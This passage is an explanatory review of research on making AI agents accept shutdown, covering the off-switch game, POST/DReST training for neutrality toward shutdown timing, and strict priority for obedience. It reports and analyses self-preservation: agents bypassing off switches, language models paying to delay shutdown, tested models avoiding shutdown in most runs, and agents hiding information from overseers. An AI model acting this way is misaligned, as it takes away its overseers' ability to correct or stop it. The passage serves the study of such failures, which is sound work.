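Liu and colleagues observed what happens when the set of possible rewards excludes the true one. One version of their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which produces a smaller set and less caution. This version performed worse when they evaluated the agents on worst-case rewards that used features absent from training, such as commuting time in the traffic simulation. The version with the broader set lost very little performance.

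Xu and colleagues also assume in their proof that the reward model's architecture can express the true reward. That assumption fails for the pooled comparisons described earlier, where people's choices form a cycle, so no assignment of scores can fit them.

Making the set very large can prevent the agent from learning anything from the reward. Suppose the set contains a reward and its exact opposite, as the unrestricted explanations of the muffin eater did. Any policy that gains over the reference under one loses by the same amount under the other, so no policy has a worst-case gain above zero, and none does better than copying the reference. Under worst-case regret, the agent does best with an expected return halfway between the best and worst possible returns, for instance by tossing a coin between the two policies that produce them.

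As the budget grows, Wang and colleagues' method also gradually approaches an equal probability for every answer. That is tolerable with three sensible answers, but a language model that gave equal probability to every string it could produce would output gibberish. Training on sampled answers avoids that extreme because the model rarely samples gibberish, but the mathematics gives no reason to prefer a large budget.

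The size of the set must be based on evidence of how wrong the learned reward is. Wang and colleagues propose a pilot test that compares the learned reward's scores with a stronger reward model's scores on answers from the starting policy. They then enlarge the set as the trained policy's KL divergence from the starting policy grows. They prove that this divergence, plus a term that depends on errors under the starting policy, limits the average error under the trained policy. The second term is unknown, though, and one rare but enormous error can dominate it. A developer can check the size of the set more directly by asking people to judge answers from the partly trained policy, where errors matter most. Adding those judgements to the training data can also rule out some of the wrong rewards, so the agent needs less caution afterwards.

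## Whether uncertain or incomplete preferences make agents easier to correct

New human judgements can improve an agent only if people can interrupt and change it. An agent with a fixed objective has a reason to stop them, because it can't finish its task once someone switches it off. Some researchers hope to remove this reason by not giving the agent a single known utility function. One proposal makes the agent uncertain which utility function is correct. Another gives it incomplete preferences, so it doesn't rank an early shutdown against a late one.

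### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot whose goal is to maximise a person's utility, which only she knows. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

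Suppose the robot thinks the action is equally likely to be worth 3 or −2 to her.

| Robot's choice | If the action is worth 3 | If the action is worth −2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

Waiting beats acting by 1 point because the person blocks the action exactly when it would harm her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for someone who always decides correctly. The robot gains if it believes the action could be either good or bad for her.

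The robot gains from waiting only because her decision carries information, as the customer's answer did for the courier that could phone. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.25, because lightning would stop good and bad actions equally often.

### Confidence, mistakes and wrong priors

As the robot learns what the person wants, it has less to gain from waiting. The last column of the table gives the error rate at which the gain disappears, if the person is equally likely to err whether the action is good or bad.

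| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if she never errs | Gain from waiting | Error rate that removes the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 40% |
| 90% | 2.5 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 7% |
| 99% | 2.95 | 2.97 | 0.02 | 0.7% |

Even a small penalty for waiting can therefore matter. If waiting lowers the payoff by 0.1, a robot that is more than 95 per cent confident will act at once, however reliable the person is.

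One reply is that a robot which has learned correctly also needs less correction. At 99 per cent confidence, the person loses only 0.02 on average when the robot bypasses the switch. Bypassing it is sometimes the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch.

People may also err less when more is at stake. If the person is noisily rational, she might allow the good action 95 per cent of the time and the harmful one 12 per cent of the time. Waiting is then still worth 1.31. For a robot whose beliefs about the action's value form a bell curve with average μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

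σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × P(correction).

Responsiveness measures how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises. P(correction) is the chance that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decision depends on the action's value, and the second is what it would lose if she pressed the switch at random.

These replies depend on the robot's confidence being justified. Suppose its designer makes it certain that the action is worth 3 when it is really worth −2. The robot will treat any attempt to switch it off as a mistake, so it will bypass the switch if it expects an attempt. Making the robot less certain reduces this danger but can make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its value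 more when it had more actions to choose from. They left a fuller study of wrong models to later work.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a request to shut down can correct a confident agent, particularly when a catastrophe is possible. Suppose an action is worth 3 with probability 99.9 per cent and −1,000 otherwise, for an expected value of about 2. A person who is wrong 5 per cent of the time then asks the agent to stop. The probability of catastrophe rises from 0.1 per cent to about 1.9 per cent, and the expected value of continuing falls to about −16. An agent that cares about her utility will now prefer to shut down. But if the agent's prior probability of catastrophe were zero, no number of requests would raise it.

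The agent also has to care about the human's utility. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) object that giving an agent this goal seems to require having already solved the alignment problem. Thorstad replies that imperfect alignment may be enough, since a dog that sometimes disobeys its owner still won't eat him. That may be true of many agents, but it is less reassuring about an agent whose goals generalise badly, which is the kind people would most need to switch off.

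Another difficulty is that the robot in the game can learn only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide for itself whether to act.

### Forced choices that look like mistakes

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reformulates the problem as a game of incomplete information, in which Nature first draws the action's value. Benavoli and colleagues object that this version models an irrational person as someone who minimises her own utility, and that its robot never learns her preferences. In their version, the person sends the robot a message about her preferences, and the robot uses it to estimate her utility before acting.

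A robot provably always stays under the supervision of a fully rational person. If the person isn't fully rational, the robot stays under supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about her utility. A reward model that outputs one score for each answer and no measure of confidence doesn't meet this condition.

Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person appears to have limited rationality when she is forced to choose between incomparable options. In the off-switch game, this makes her decisions seem less worth waiting for to the robot.

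The courier expert shows how this could happen. She picked Fast over Fast-minus 90 per cent of the time, but the best single score predicted only 76 per cent. A robot that relied on that score would estimate her error rate on this comparison at 24 per cent instead of 10 per cent. Suppose it applies that estimate to the off-switch game and is 75 per cent confident that its action is good. Acting is worth 1.75. Waiting is worth 1.98 at her actual error rate, but the robot would calculate 1.59 and wrongly decide not to wait.

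The size of this effect depends on the learner. A learner that treats an even split in a person's answers as a tie may infer that little is at stake, not that she is careless. Her wavering between Fast and Careful is also poor evidence about whether she would recognise a dangerous action, so a better model would estimate her reliability separately for different kinds of decision. But if she cannot mark two options as incomparable on the questionnaire, the learner has little basis for distinguishing incomparability from a tie or carelessness.

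### Preferences only between equal lifespans

Earlier work by Thornley shows why an agent with complete preferences might interfere with its off switch. Under several assumptions, the agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with one. It will do neither only if it finds the two prospects exactly equally good, but an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one.

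*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. A trajectory's length is the time until shutdown. The agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories but none between trajectories of different lengths. For instance, it prefers collecting two coins to one before a shutdown at noon, and three coins to two before a shutdown at midnight, but has no preference between either noon trajectory and either midnight one.

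In practice, an agent can rarely choose when it is shut down, but it may be able to change the probability of an early or late shutdown. In a test question from a later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, by Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), a language model has to draft a speech for a mayor. The model can spend time making a late shutdown more likely, which leaves less time for the speech.

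| Choice | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 60% chance, speech scores 4 | 40% chance, speech scores 9 | 6.0 |
| Pay to change the odds | 30% chance, speech scores 3 | 70% chance, speech scores 8 | 6.5 |

A model that maximises its expected score will accept a speech that is 1 point worse in exchange for a longer expected lifespan. A POST agent will not, because the speech is worse no matter when shutdown comes, and the agent has no preference for a longer lifespan. Thornley calls the resulting condition *Neutrality*, meaning that the agent never accepts a lower score to shift probability between different lifespans. It acts roughly as if it were certain that it could not affect when shutdown comes.

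POST alone doesn't imply this. A utility set could contain one function for every number a, each adding a to the score if shutdown comes late. These functions give the same ranking of any two trajectories of the same length and conflicting rankings of any two of different lengths, so the set satisfies POST. But functions with a large positive a rank paying for the speech model's better odds above not paying, while those with a large negative a rank it below. The two choices are therefore incomparable, and the agent might pick either. Thornley needs further conditions to prove that the agent will refuse to pay, and argues that competent agents will probably meet them.

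Neutrality also has limits as a safeguard. A neutral agent may delay shutdown if doing so sacrifices nothing, or if the same action improves its work for every length of time it might run. It also has no reason to repair a broken off switch if the repair takes any effort. In the off-switch game, by contrast, an uncertain robot benefits from keeping the switch working.

### A reward that falls with repetition

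To train POST agents, Thornley and colleagues use a *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories*, or DReST. The agent plays a series of short episodes in the same environment and earns less for lengths it has already chosen often. For each coin of value c, the reward in episode i is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here N is the number of earlier episodes with the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect at that length. The designer sets λ between 0 and 1, so the reward falls as N rises. Dividing by m stops a long episode from earning more just because it contains more coins.

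Suppose an episode can be short or long and λ is 0.9. The best coin is worth 2 in a short episode and 3 in a long one, and the agent always collects the best coin for the length it chooses.

| Episode | Length chosen | Earlier episodes of that length | Reward | Reward for the other length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Short | 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 3 | Long | 0 | 1.11 | 0.90 |
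| 4 | Short | 2 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

The four rewards total 4.01, compared with the 3.70 that four short episodes would have earned. Collecting a coin worth 1 in a short episode would halve that episode's reward, so the agent still has a reason to take the best coin.

The agent could also avoid repetition by alternating between short and long episodes. To prevent this, Thornley and colleagues make the episodes look identical, so that the agent can't tell which one it is in or what it did before. Any fixed choice then repeats in every episode, so tossing a fair coin does better. They prove that every optimal policy chooses all the available lengths with equal probability and collects as much as possible at each length.

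DReST can require an agent to choose randomly, which an ordinary Markov reward can't, because its reward depends on earlier episodes that the agent cannot observe. The agent still receives one number at a time, so a scalar training signal can produce choices that no single utility function over trajectories explains. The method may fail if an agent finds some trace of its earlier choices and learns to alternate instead of choosing randomly.

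Thornley and colleagues measure the result with two scores. *Usefulness* is the expected share of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means available in an episode of the length it chose. *Neutrality*, as a score, is the entropy of the lengths:

−Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length).

With two lengths, the entropy of the agent's choice is 0 bits if the agent always picks the same one, 0.72 if it picks one of them 80 per cent of the time, and 1 if it picks each half the time.

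The first tests of DReST used nine small gridworlds, each with coins and a button that delayed shutdown. The agents trained for 131,072 episodes with a simple learning algorithm that stores its choices in a table, and they learned to be both useful and neutral. They did not need many more episodes to learn to collect coins well than agents trained with a conventional reward.

### Larger agents and language models

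Cullen and colleagues extended the method to neural networks, using two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. They tested the networks on gridworlds that were not used in training.

| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, conventional reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, conventional reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The DReST agents were more useful and more neutral. Agents with the conventional reward did better on the training gridworlds, so Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice helped prevent overfitting.

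The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also fine-tunes two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each of the 2,048 training prompts describes a task and offers a better and a worse result for a short run and for a long run. After training, both models split their choices almost evenly between the two better results, and they scored at least 0.998 for neutrality and 1.000 for usefulness on new kinds of task.

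The harder test used 500 questions like the one about the mayor's speech, in which the models could give something up to make a late shutdown more likely. The models had not trained on gambles of this kind.

| Model | Average probability of paying, before and after training | Questions where paying was the likelier choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62% → 30% | 59% → 1% |
| Llama | 42% → 23% | 53% → 0% |

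Training clearly moved the models in the intended direction, but Neutrality requires an agent never to pay, and a model that samples its answers from these probabilities would still pay in 30 or 23 per cent of cases. The result looks nearly complete in the last column only because that column leaves out every choice with a probability below one half.

### A missing preference or a trained habit

Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. On this definition, training an agent to choose randomly is the same as removing its preference. Someone who thinks of preference as a judgement that explains choices will want more evidence that the preference is gone.

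An agent may choose at random between options that it finds either incomparable or equally good, but improving one option distinguishes the two cases. In an earlier experiment with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, Cullen and colleagues drew the coin values at random, so the long option was better by 1 to 25 coins. Over 1,000 test prompts, the model chose the best long option 436 times and the best short option 564 times. Its average neutrality was 0.966, which means it split its choices almost evenly on most prompts, whatever the difference in coins, as an agent with no preference between lengths would.

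An agent would also behave the same way if it had merely learned to choose at random whenever a prompt mentions two lengths. To separate these explanations, we need choices where they lead to different behaviour. When the same small model could influence a human overseer in order to run for longer, training reduced how often it did so from 91 to 47 per cent. Choosing at random would also give about 50 per cent, so we can't use that result to tell the explanations apart.

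The results for the larger models are more informative because both fell well below 50 per cent. The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also reports control questions that vary how influencing shutdown affects the model's score. Qwen tended to influence shutdown when that improved its score at every length, was close to indifferent when it made no difference, and weakly avoided it when it lowered the score. This is roughly the pattern Neutrality requires. Llama became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every length, which looks more like a habit of leaving shutdown alone.

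For safety, how far the behaviour extends matters more than what it is called. A habit of leaving shutdown alone might be safer than Neutrality in some situations, but a designer would need to know what triggers it. In all these tests, the prompt states the odds and scores. An agent working on a long task would have to notice for itself that copying a file or persuading a colleague could affect when it is shut down. Nobody has shown that the training carries over to such cases. The disputes over money pumps also leave open whether an agent that plans far ahead would keep acting as if its preferences were incomplete.

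### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much. Suppose an agent can freely choose between a short run, where it can collect 1 coin, and a long run, where it can collect 100. An agent that always chooses the long run earns 100 coins, while a neutral agent that chooses between them with equal probability earns 50.5 on average. Both agents score 1 for usefulness, because that measure compares the coins collected only with those available at the chosen length. Adding coins to the long run can make the loss arbitrarily large.

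Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. Thornley replies that deployed agents will rarely face such a choice. They will usually be unsure when shutdown will come, and a neutral agent will then take the odds as given and work well whatever happens. This answers the coin-toss example but not the whole objection. If a breakdown counts as a shutdown, a neutral courier has no reason to spend ten minutes on maintenance that would let it run for another year. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested how useful neutral agents are in the everyday sense, though they plan to.

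Whether uncertain or incomplete preferences are worth their drawbacks depends on how hard it is to make agents accept shutdown by other means. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling the models to allow it reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

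Thorstad concludes that the evidence doesn't yet justify a burdensome remedy. The experiment involved no serious harm, and clearer instructions mostly worked. But it tested models from 2025 that had little to gain from deceiving anyone. Thornley and colleagues want a safeguard for advanced agents whose goals have gone wrong, which might understand a clear instruction and still have a reason to evade it.

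### Giving shutdown strict priority

Benavoli and colleagues propose another remedy, ranking obedience to a shutdown instruction strictly above the task. They start by assuming *mutual preferential independence*, meaning that a person's preferences about shutdown don't depend on her preferences about the task, or vice versa. Her utility is then the sum of one number for the task and another for shutdown.

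Suppose continuing to work is worth 10 to the agent, and being off earns a bonus of b. If b is less than 10, the agent keeps working whether or not anyone tells it to stop. If b is more than 10, it shuts down even when people want it to continue. No value of b makes the agent both useful and obedient, because neither value depends on what people have said.

The obvious solution is to make the bonus depend on the instruction, as Benavoli and colleagues do. If the person says "shut down", she prefers the agent to be off, and if she says "carry on", she prefers it to be on. Thorstad makes a similar point about his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but would rather drop it if asked. Benavoli and colleagues admit that this simple dependence is hard to learn from preference data.

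A finite bonus for obeying fails if the task is valuable enough. With a bonus of 100, the agent will ignore the instruction when continuing is worth 150. Benavoli and colleagues therefore have the agent compare options by obedience first and use task value only to break ties. This ranking violates continuity, so no ordinary scalar reward can represent it exactly.

The assumption of independence is doubtful even apart from the instruction. How much someone wants a delivery robot to stop may depend on whether it is parked or halfway across a railway line. If the value of an immediate shutdown varies with the task, a simple sum is a poor model, and showing that sums fail doesn't show that every alternative needs infinite differences in value. When the designer can put an upper limit on what any task is worth, a bonus above that limit makes the agent obey whenever it is certain what it has been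 told.

Uncertainty is harder to handle. Suppose an agent is trained to minimise, above all else, the chance of missing a shutdown instruction. It should keep checking its messages as long as each check reduces that chance by even one in a billion, and it may never make the delivery. The designer can avoid this by forbidding the agent to evade an instruction it has clearly received, instead of asking it to minimise the probability of disobedience. Someone then has to decide what counts as clearly received and whose instructions count, since an unconditional duty to obey would again let the toddler control the car.

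Strict priority for obedience doesn't by itself stop an agent from influencing which instruction it receives. An agent that obeys "carry on" and finishes its work is as obedient as one that obeys "shut down" and leaves the work undone. Because the two outcomes tie on obedience, the agent ranks them by how well they serve the task. It therefore prefers to hear "carry on" and has a reason to hide whatever might lead someone to say "shut down". Neutrality addresses that motive directly by making the agent unwilling to give anything up to delay shutdown, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey once the instruction arrives. A designer worried about both problems might combine strict priority with neutrality, though no experiment so far has trained an agent that way.
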